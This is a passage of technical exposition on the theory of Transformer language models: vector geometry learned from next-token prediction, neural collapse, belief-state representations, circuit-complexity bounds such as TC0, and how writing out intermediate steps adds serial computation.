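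The other part separates the words that follow a context from those that never do. Softmax gives a word a probability of exactly zero only if its score is infinitely far below the others, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. This part therefore grows without limit and comes to determine the direction of the vectors. It depends on which words follow a context, but not on how often each one does. If its singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, the word vectors approach the direction of UΣ^(1/2) and the context vectors that of Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ, apart from a shared rotation. The centred matrix S̃ is a close proxy for this part, though this has been proved only for symmetric cases and is otherwise supported by experiments. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts, until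 the loss was almost at its minimum. The angles between its vectors closely resembled the predicted ones.

The theory makes a large simplification by assuming that training can choose each context vector h_j freely and independently of the others, but a network computes h_j from the words of the context, using the same weights for all contexts. The assumption makes the mathematics tractable but removes those words from the problem, so two contexts can resemble each other only through what follows them. The theory also predicts nothing about contexts missing from the training data, which matter most for reasoning.

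The analysis also assumes that the vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but large models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and vectors with only a few thousand entries. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect such models to keep the strongest factors, and a preliminary test with a simpler loss supported this.

Natural text gives messier results than a table of organisms. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from each of two sources, a collection of simple stories and Wikipedia articles. Most single factors meant nothing to a human reader, but combinations of the first five to seven gave recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2. Factorising the matrix for its training data would have taken too much computation, so they took the factors from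 the model's own word vectors instead. The result shows that GPT-2's vectors are organised by meaning, but it doesn't test whether they match the matrix.

### Why broad distinctions come first

To study the order of learning, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between WH and S̃, for which exact solutions exist. If the vectors start out very small and aligned with the factors, each factor grows independently. Let s be the strength that the network has learned so far for a factor whose full strength is σ. With a suitable unit of time,

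ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

Growth is slow at first because s is the product of a word part and a context part, both of which start near zero, and the gradient on each part is proportional to the other. While s is small, it grows like e^(2σt), so a factor with a larger σ leaves this slow phase sooner. When the starting values are tiny, the time it takes to leave is proportional to 1/σ. In the small example above, the network would separate animals from plants in 58 per cent of the time it needed to tell a dog from a trout.

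No one has proved this for cross-entropy, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order. Their two-layer Transformer distinguished animal contexts from plant contexts by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It learned finer categories, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

The strength of a factor also depends on frequency. Suppose that half of the possible next words each follow 100 contexts, while the other half each follow only one. Distinctions among the common words then have a singular value of √100 = 10, and distinctions among the rare words have a singular value of 1, so the rare ones take ten times as long to learn. The model therefore learns a distinction late if it matters only in unusual contexts, however simple it is. This gives a second reason to expect rare reasoning skills to appear late in training, in addition to their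 small share of the average loss.

### Contexts that never repeat

This account relies on different contexts sharing next words. Short contexts often do, since "The girl ate the" occurs many times with many continuations. But a context of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice, so the data contain just one next token for it, and its column in S has a single 1. After centring, the cosine of the angle between any two such columns with different next tokens is −1/(V − 1), where V is the number of possible next tokens. If V is 8, the cosine is about −0.14.

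The theory then predicts that a context ending in "car" will be as far from one ending in "truck" as from one ending in "dog", and that all contexts with the same next token will share one vector. Vardan Papyan and colleagues described this arrangement in image classifiers in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It arises when all labels are equally common, the vectors have enough entries, and training continues until the loss is close to zero. A language model in this state would retain nothing about the meaning of a context except the identity of the next token, but real models clearly retain more.

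Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, investigated this puzzle with artificial languages in which every context is unique. The simplest has 800 examples, each made up of an identification number that occurs only once, a shade of red or blue, and a kind of circle, square, triangle or star. For example, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are eight labels, and nothing in the loss makes "red circle" more closely related to "red square" than to "blue star".

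The researchers trained Transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 epochs and compared the final-layer vectors of every pair of examples. If the vectors reflect meaning, the similarity of a pair should depend on whether the two examples share a colour, a shape or both. After neural collapse, it should depend only on whether they have the same label. Around epoch 30, the similarities followed the shared attributes, in some models almost perfectly. Later, this pattern faded and the similarities came to follow the labels instead. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so limited vector size does not explain the early structure. That structure also appeared when the researchers compared only examples with different labels.

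The early structure can arise because contexts share words, which is exactly what the free choice of context vectors leaves out. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model that adds up the vectors of the input tokens and scales the sum to length 1. With 100 examples per label, "red" occurs in 400 examples and each identification number in one. An update that moves the vector for "red" therefore moves every red example. Under some assumptions about the starting weights, the first gradient step changes the examples' vectors in proportion to

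W(I + mBᵀB)

where m is the number of examples per label and BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. A red circle moves towards its own label with a weight of 201, towards the four labels that share its colour or shape with a weight of 100, and towards the other three with a weight of 0.

But this arrangement doesn't have the lowest possible loss. A vector of fixed length that points partly towards "red square" gives that wrong label extra probability, so removing that component lowers the loss further. The identification numbers let the model do this separately for each example. Zhao and colleagues prove that the structure by meaning disappears if training reaches the lowest possible loss, but they assume that training reaches it. Without the scaling to length 1, the structure remains at the end of training even in theory.

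Two more elaborate languages gave similar results. In one, the categories of a sentence's subject and verb determined the category of its object. In the other, the relevant word depended on how brackets nested. In the bracket language, the structure by meaning was still faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, and it was strongest in models with short vectors.

The main implication for large models is that training can organise contexts by meaning even when each context is unique. It is less clear whether large models ever lose this structure later in training. Developers typically use most of their pretraining text about once, so the training loss stays far from zero, which suggests that large models remain in the early stage. Zhao and colleagues did not test single-pass training and list it as an open question. They also computed the loss on only one token per example, whereas a language model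 predicts every token, including those after short contexts that do repeat. These short contexts may help to start the organisation by meaning, or they may be too few to matter. Collapse would not necessarily be harmful, since researchers have linked it to good performance on new images. The experiments do not show whether the early structure helps a model with new examples.

### Belief states

Grouping contexts by meaning is useful, but predicting a text also requires keeping track of things that the text never states outright. Suppose that someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with a probability of 0.9 and coin B with a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability that it is coin A is

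(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 0.64

The probability of another head is then 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76, up from 0.70 before the first toss. If the second toss is a tail, coin A's probability drops to 0.26 and the probability of a head on the next toss drops to 0.61. The two coins' probabilities make up the belief state, which is all an ideal predictor needs from the past tosses.

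The coin stays the same throughout, but in general the hidden state can change as the text goes on. A hidden Markov model describes such a process. At each step it produces a token and moves to a new hidden state, or stays where it is. For each token x, a matrix T^(x) holds the probability of producing x and moving from state i to state j. If the row vector η is the current belief state, the new one after token x is

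η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is simply the probability of x. For the coins, T^(heads) has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the calculation above.

A belief state can contain more than the next-token probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the random bit comes next. Someone who reads "10" can't tell which of the two bits was the random one. Both readers should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next bit. For the bit after that, the first reader should be certain of a 0, while the second should give 1 a probability of 0.75.

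Shai and colleagues tested whether Transformers trained only on next-token prediction represent belief states. They trained a four-layer Transformer with 64-dimensional vectors on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, then fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the ideal belief states. Those belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a plane in the residual stream contained nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs and refitted the map, the fitted points clustered in the middle of the triangle, so the linear map alone had not created the pattern.

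In that process, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so any accurate predictor would contain information about it. A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal belief states with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The network therefore distinguished belief states that have the same next-token probabilities. These distinctions were spread over several layers and had largely disappeared by the last layer, which only has to produce the next-token scores.

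Next-token training could preserve such distinctions because two texts that call for the same prediction now may call for different predictions later, and the loss covers those later tokens too. For a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward, there is a proof that an optimal predictor must keep everything relevant to the whole future. A Transformer can go back to earlier tokens through attention, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, and Shai and colleagues present the claim for Transformers as a hypothesis that their results support. The linear layout isn't logically necessary, since a hand-built Transformer solves the task with the three bits without laying out its belief states linearly.

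Later experiments extended the result to processes with several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate processes. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks used about 10. Early in training, they tended to track the processes separately even when the processes depended on each other and separate tracking made predictions somewhat less accurate. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that a Transformer also represented the belief states of two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992.

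Evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, subtly altered the model's internal vectors. A new Transformer with 110 million weights, trained only on this text, tracked an ideal observer's belief about the variable with an R² of 0.49. The most probable value according to its internal vectors was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer. A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped at random, instead of moving around the ring, still reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the tracking came from clues in the latest words and little from knowledge of how the variable moves.

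In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six existing language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights. They gave each one 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, most of which were newly designed and so unlikely to be in its training data. The language models had to infer the process from the letters alone. A linear map recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Some of this fit was probably an artefact, because it was also surprisingly good for many sequences without any long-range structure.

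Balcells and colleagues then changed the internal vectors directly, replacing the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. The predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied. A randomly chosen belief did not produce the intended shift. So the models use this information, at least to predict the next token. The researchers could not determine whether the part that goes beyond the next token affects later predictions.

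### From a representation to a procedure

In these findings, networks infer hidden features of the process behind a text and retain information that becomes useful only later. This is evidence that next-token training produces more than statistics about neighbouring words. It also supports a modest version of Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding the reality behind the text, at least when that reality is a process with a few hidden states. The same reasoning suggests that a model trained on board game moves should represent the position on the board.

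But finding a belief state in a network doesn't show how the network computed it. In the 2024 experiments, the inputs were at most ten tokens long, drawn from three symbols or fewer. That allows at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of length ten, and training used at least 64 million samples, so the network must have encountered the common ones many times. It could have learned the update rule and applied it token by token, or learned a mapping from short sequences to belief states that would fail on longer ones. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network contains a circuit for updating beliefs.

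An exact belief state for natural language would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model can keep only a compressed version, and nobody knows what it discards. The idea that models approximate belief states also doesn't settle whether they can reason. After a multiplication problem, for example, the ideal belief state already includes the product, so saying that a model approximates it assumes that the model can multiply. A Transformer also has a fixed number of layers in which to get the result that the update rule for belief states gets by working through the text one token at a time.

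## What can a Transformer compute in one forward pass?

Within one layer of a Transformer, each position can use information from all earlier positions at once, but what one position computes in layer 10 can't reach other positions until layer 11. If each step in a chain depends on the result of the previous one, the chain can be no longer than some fixed multiple of the number of layers, however long the text is. A recurrent network doesn't have this limit because it updates its state once per token, so it performs a thousand sequential updates over a thousand tokens.

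The ceiling matters only for problems that can't be solved without a long chain of steps. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps. But a group of people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Complexity theorists use circuits to study which problems allow this kind of rearrangement, and their results also apply to Transformers.

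### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes its output from its inputs, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to time and size to the amount of hardware. One circuit handles inputs of one length only, so solving a problem in general takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Three classes of problems matter here, and all of them allow the size to grow no faster than some power of n:

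| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, plus AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | constant |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | constant |
| NC1 | NOT, plus AND and OR gates with two inputs | proportional to log n |

Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because constant-depth circuits can't compute a majority without majority gates. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 is also strictly smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it.

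### Turning a Transformer into a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a TC0 circuit family can reproduce everything a Transformer computes in one forward pass. The proof assumes that the internal values at each position take up at most c · log₂ n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. That is enough to store the address of any other position, but not the whole input. GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens as input, so an address takes 11 bits.

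The proof replaces the Transformer with gates, one layer at a time. A function with an input of c · log₂ n bits has only 2^(c · log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store it as a lookup table. One AND gate recognises each possible input, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. Including NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 for any such function. Such tables can compute the score between two positions, multiply a value by its attention weight, and carry out the feed-forward part.

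The circuit has to compute the average in an attention head by adding n numbers, because the average depends on all n positions and a table would need exponentially many rows. Adding the numbers mostly requires counting how many of them have a 1 in each binary place. AND and OR gates can't count in constant depth, but a majority gate padded with constant inputs can test whether at least k of its other inputs are 1.

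Let D be the constant depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. A layer needs two such sums, one for the denominator of softmax and one for the weighted average, and three lookup tables in a row, so its depth is 9 + 2D. The embeddings take another 3. A Transformer with L layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2D)L

For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200D, whether the input has ten tokens or ten billion. Membership in TC0 requires this constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a simple program can write out the circuit for any input length n, so the family can't have a separately chosen answer built into each circuit.

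The class depends on how one models attention and precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known bounds in their 2026 survey:

| Attention | Precision | Problems solvable in one pass lie in |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on one position with the highest score | unlimited (any fractions) | AC0 |
| Softmax, or equal weight on all positions with the highest score | a constant number of bits | AC0 |
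| Softmax, or equal weight on all positions with the highest score | proportional to log n | TC0 |

Real models use softmax and 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so the middle row seems to describe them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that row's bound with the rounding that real hardware performs. But with a constant number of bits, a model can't spread its attention evenly over a very long input, because the weight on each token, 1/n, eventually rounds to zero. Theorists therefore usually let precision grow slowly with n.

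The second and third bounds are essentially tight, because Transformers can compute everything in the corresponding class if their vectors may also get longer as the input does. The first bound is not tight, since there are AC0 problems that no Transformer attending to one position at a time can solve. Higher precision is unlikely to let Transformers compute anything outside TC0, because *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice. All these results concern a single pass and no longer apply in this form once a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back.

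### Parity and permutation tracking

The parity problem is to decide whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. One way to solve it is to read the string from left to right and flip a light switch at every 1. The order of the flips doesn't affect the switch's final position, so the steps don't have to be done in sequence, and counting the ones is enough. The number of ones is odd if it is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4, and so on. A circuit can make all these tests at the same time, so parity is in TC0.

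*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how a single Transformer layer can determine whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. An attention head gives all positions equal weight, so its output is the proportion of ones. For the string 101101, the proportion is 4/6, which corresponds to a count of 4. The feed-forward part then maps 4 to "even". It has to store the right answer for every possible count, so it must get wider as the strings get longer.

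Following objects through a series of swaps looks similar, except that the order of the swaps matters. Suppose boxes 1 to 5 hold objects A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Someone swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. Object E ends up in box 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, E ends up in box 1, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to locate it.

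Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use this kind of problem to show what Transformers and some related architectures probably can't compute. They rely on a theorem from the 1980s by David Barrington, who proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. He did this by turning logic gates into permutations (rearrangements of the objects). Let a and b be two permutations, and perform a only if one input is true and b only if another input is true. Now carry out the series

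a, b, undo a, undo b

If either input is false, the permutations cancel and the objects return to their places. If both are true, then for suitable choices of a and b the objects end up rearranged, because order matters. The series therefore acts as an AND gate. With five objects, the result can be the same type of permutation as a and b, so it can be used in another such series, and so on indefinitely. Each level makes the series four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a series of about 4^(log₂ n) = n² permutations. With four objects or fewer, repeated nesting eventually produces no rearrangement, and tracking the objects is in TC0.

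If a Transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through every series of permutations, TC0 would equal NC1. Merrill and colleagues show that the same obstacle occurs in more familiar tasks. Chess pieces can represent the five objects and moves the permutations, if the notation gives only the start and end squares of each move. Python code that swaps the entries of a list has the same structure, as does a story in which people trade coins. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its test problem because any other state-tracking task in NC1 can be converted into a permutation problem. A network may represent the board well in ordinary games, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to track chess games of unlimited length in this notation.

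Merrill and colleagues prove the same TC0 bound for state-space models such as Mamba, which look recurrent but can be trained in parallel like Transformers. A simple recurrent network, by contrast, can track the permutations with a single layer. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal propose a general trade-off in which any architecture as easy to run in parallel as a Transformer will face similar limits. They add that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the functions a model can represent, though they have no evidence for this.

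### What the TC0 bound leaves open

The claim that Transformers can't track five objects depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which no one has proved. For all we know, TC0 might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, in which case the bound would exclude very little of practical interest.

Although its circuits have constant depth, TC0 includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers of any length. So if a model fails to multiply two 20-digit numbers in one forward pass, the TC0 bound can't explain why.

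More importantly for actual models, the bound applies as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that it doesn't rule out solving hard problems on short inputs. It also doesn't establish how short those inputs must be. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) considers questions that require following k relations in a row, such as who a person's teacher's neighbour is. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the number of layers must in general grow with k, but the argument doesn't establish how fast, because precise lower bounds for threshold circuits are hard to prove.

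The bound also applies only to solutions that are correct on every possible input, so a model could correctly follow every exchange of objects in the stories people actually write without violating it. The bound doesn't show which TC0 functions gradient descent finds.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid the unproved separation by choosing a problem that exploits the causal mask. The input contains the tables of L functions and a query, and the task is to look up one result after another:

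i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_(L−1))

The tables come in reverse order, with f_L first and the query w at the end, so the mask prevents the positions that hold a table from computing which entry is needed for the query. Later positions have to get that information through attention.

The earlier paper *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) analysed a single layer in this way, for the composition f(g(x)). In its argument, three people, Faye, Grace and Xavier, hold f, g and x respectively. Faye doesn't know which entry of f matters, so she must describe the whole table. If f maps 1,000 items to 1,000 items, that takes about 1,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10,000 bits. If a layer can pass on fewer bits than that, the answer must sometimes be wrong.

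The proof is much harder with several layers, because later messages can depend on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues treat each layer as one round of messages between parts of the input. After each round, they find a large set of possible tables that look the same from the later positions. After L rounds, some of these tables still require different answers, but the model gives the same output for all of them, so it must get at least one wrong.

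Let H be the number of attention heads, d the length of a head's vectors and p the number of bits per number. Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer Transformer can't solve the task if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

With L + 1 layers, a Transformer can do the task with a width that grows only as a power of log n. A Transformer without a causal mask needs only about log L layers for the same task. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) has since used the same method to prove limits for a related problem.

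Chen and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation for why real models fail at multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles. It doesn't explain the mistakes of any existing model, because it applies only to inputs far longer than any they receive. With two layers, the exponent is 2⁻⁸ = 1/256. The original Transformer has eight heads with vectors of length 64, so at 16 bits per number, H · d · p is 8,192. The theorem would apply to a two-layer model of this width only if the input had at least 8,192²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with about 1,000 digits. With more layers, the input would have to be even longer. The theorem is still important because it proves that one extra layer can make a fundamental difference.

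### What extra layers buy

Explicit constructions, unlike lower bounds, show how many layers are enough to solve a problem. The box-swapping problem needs far fewer layers than there are swaps. A swap is a rule for where the contents of each of the five boxes go, and two swaps in a row make another rule of the same kind. A Transformer can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rules in pairs, and so on, just as the group of people added numbers. Combining eight swaps takes three rounds, and combining a million takes 20.

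Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves to a new state with each input symbol. A Transformer can simulate T steps exactly with a number of layers proportional to log T. The number of layers doesn't need to grow with T for the many automata that can be built from counters that wrap around, like the light switch, and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. Liu and colleagues call such parallel methods "shortcuts", but these methods are correct on every input up to length T, unlike rules that only fit the training data.

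They then trained small Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols and giving the correct state at every position. For every automaton, including the one that tracks five objects, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent of states right on new sequences of the same length. There were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised the answers. More complex automata needed more layers, as the theory predicts. But accuracy fell on longer sequences, so the networks hadn't learned a method that works at every length.

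Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turn the logarithm into specific numbers. For any task that a finite automaton can perform, they construct a Transformer that handles n tokens with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each doubling of the input costs four more layers. Conversely, L layers are enough for inputs of at least 2^((L−9)/4) tokens:

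| Layers | Input length that the construction guarantees |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 54 tokens |
| 80 | about 220,000 tokens |
| 100 | about 7 million tokens |

The paper's introduction gives figures about twice as large for 32 and 80 layers, but the values in the table follow from the theorem. Widening the network is a poor substitute for adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any power of n.

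They also tested whether training comes close to this theoretical depth. They trained Transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series of permutations of five objects, up to 1,024 permutations long, again with the correct result at every position. For each depth, they took the best run and recorded how far into a series it stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. The results fit the line

L = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

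with an R² of 0.93. Each doubling of the length therefore cost 4.8 layers, close to the 4 in the construction. According to the fitted line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 permutations, 12 layers for about 55 and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model from 512 to 1,024 extended its reach by only about seven permutations. Depth limits trained networks roughly as the theory predicts, at least when each training example gives the state after every step. Ordinary text rarely does.

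### A model with a hundred layers

In practice, a hundred layers, about as many as GPT-3 has, don't limit how long a model can track five objects or any other process with a small number of states. With that many layers, the construction covers about 7 million steps, more than fit in most models' context windows. The TC0 limit therefore doesn't explain why a model of that depth loses track of a few objects after 50 swaps. More likely, training didn't find suitable weights.

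Graphs are a less favourable case. Many questions that require several steps of inference come down to whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a Transformer that answers this by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it can check. A path of at most 2k steps from i to j exists if i can reach some node m in at most k steps and m can reach j in at most k steps. The Transformer needs about 18 + 2 log₂ n layers for n nodes, so 100 layers would be enough for about a trillion nodes. But it also needs n² tokens for the graph and n³ blank tokens as working space. A graph with 100 nodes would need only 32 layers but more than a million tokens. The construction also uses some attention heads without a causal mask, which standard language models don't have.

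Combining steps in pairs works only if the combined rule stays small. The rule for five boxes is a list of five numbers, but a general table for a program with 1,000 bits of memory would need 2^1,000 rows. Unless the program has special structure, a Transformer has to carry out its steps one after another, and a hundred layers allow only a small multiple of a hundred steps. If another widely believed conjecture is true, even a number of layers proportional to log n is too few for certain problems that computers solve easily, such as deciding whether a set of statements of the form "if A and B, then C" can all be true together with some given facts. This is an ordinary kind of logical reasoning, and it is closer to the general reasoning at issue than swapping boxes is.

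The number of layers is only a rough measure of the available steps, because each layer performs several operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a more exact measure, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps such as written text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies this measure to Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B and finds an upper bound of 21,235 elementary operations in sequence for an input of 256,000 tokens. A single attention or feed-forward calculation includes many of these operations, so the number of useful reasoning steps is much smaller. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which proposes a related measure, predicts that it will grow only slowly as developers scale up standard Transformers.

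## What does writing out intermediate steps add?

When a Transformer writes a token and reads it back, a result that took all its layers to compute becomes available to its first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. The next forward pass can then use all the layers to build on that result. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can perform about 100,000 layers of computation in sequence, using the same weights in each pass.

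However, only the token itself gets back to the first layer. Layer 10 at a new position can't use what layer 50 computed at earlier positions. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, far less than the last layer's output vector. If an early layer needs a result from deep in the network, the model has to output that result as tokens.

### Tracking five objects in writing

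The problem of tracking five objects shows how this works. Number the objects 1 to 5 and start with object 1 in box 1, object 2 in box 2, and so on. A permutation is a list that states, for each box, which box its new contents come from. The three swaps from the earlier example (boxes 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4) look like this:

| Permutation in the input | Arrangement the model writes |
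|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 4, 5) | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 |
| (1, 2, 5, 4, 3) | 3, 2, 5, 4, 1 |
| (1, 4, 3, 2, 5) | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |

To write the last entry of the second arrangement, the model finds the last entry of the second permutation, which is 3, and copies the third entry of the previous arrangement, which is 1. Each entry takes two such lookups, no matter how many permutations came before, so a few layers are enough. The number of tokens, rather than the number of layers, grows with the length of the series.

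Li and colleagues trained Transformers on this problem and three others. Repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder each time also seems to require many steps in sequence, as does working out the output of a logic circuit. A shallow network can do the third, addition with remainders, in parallel. For each problem, they compared networks trained to give only the answer with networks trained to write the intermediate results first.

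Written steps also give a network more labels to learn from, which could improve its accuracy even if the steps added no computing power. The experiments controlled for this with a third group of networks, which predicted the same intermediate results while reading the input but could not read their predictions back. On the three serial problems, networks that wrote out the steps always did better than this group, and the difference was largest in networks with few layers. On the permutations, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20 per cent, no better than guessing one of five numbers. With written steps, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring.

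The researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens instead of letting the networks generate their chains freely, and they counted a chain as right only if the network predicted every token. This did not inflate the scores, because a network that passes this test would write the same chain by itself if it always chose its most probable token.

The failures without written steps are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained networks with up to 16 layers to track five objects through 100 steps in a single pass, so at least some failures at moderate lengths probably come from training rather than a lack of computing power.

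### How the number of steps matters

Theorists measure the length of a chain of thought against the length n of the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results, which depend on the type of attention and the precision:

| Tokens written | Attention | Precision | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | softmax | proportional to log n | only problems in TC0 |
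| proportional to n | equal weight on all positions with the highest score | proportional to log n | all problems that take time proportional to n, and none that take much more than n² |
| any power of n | equal weight on all positions with the highest score | proportional to log n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | equal weight on all positions with the highest score | unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute |
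| unlimited | softmax | proportional to log n | anything a Turing machine can compute |

In the last two rows, the number of steps isn't fixed in advance, so the model writes a special token to mark the end.

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. If each token is a single bit, there are only 2^(log₂ n) = n chains of length log₂ n. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about 1,000 chains of ten bits. For each chain, a separate part of the circuit checks whether the Transformer would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. All the checks run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is a higher power of n, which TC0 still allows. Li and colleagues proved the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers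 and left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

A Transformer can simulate any finite automaton on n input symbols by writing the automaton's state after each symbol, which takes a number of tokens proportional to n. With polynomially many tokens, it can decide whether a set of "if A and B, then C" statements is consistent with some given facts. Without written steps, a Transformer probably can't solve this problem even if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n. But an ordinary computer can generate the same t tokens in roughly (n + t)² operations, because each new token requires attending to all earlier ones. A problem that takes exponential time on an ordinary computer therefore also needs an exponentially long chain.

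### Simulating a Turing machine

The result for polynomial time comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which shows how a Transformer can imitate any Turing machine by generating one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

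The Transformer has nowhere to store a tape that keeps changing, because it can't alter tokens it has already written. Instead, each token records one step of the machine, namely its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the Transformer reconstructs the one cell it needs:

1. It adds up all past moves to find the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
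3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step. If the head has never been there, the cell still has its original content.

A feed-forward layer then looks up the rule for this state and symbol. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens record "write a, move right", "write b, move right" and "write c, move left". The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote b, so the machine now reads b.

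The hard part is finding the earlier visit, because attention computes averages and not sums. At position i, the first step gives the head's position h divided by i, and the divisor differs from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, the rescaling that Transformers apply to their vectors. From the numbers h/i and 1/i, the network forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and scales it to length 1. The scaling removes the common factor 1/i, so the result depends only on h. For two head positions q and k, the dot product of these vectors is

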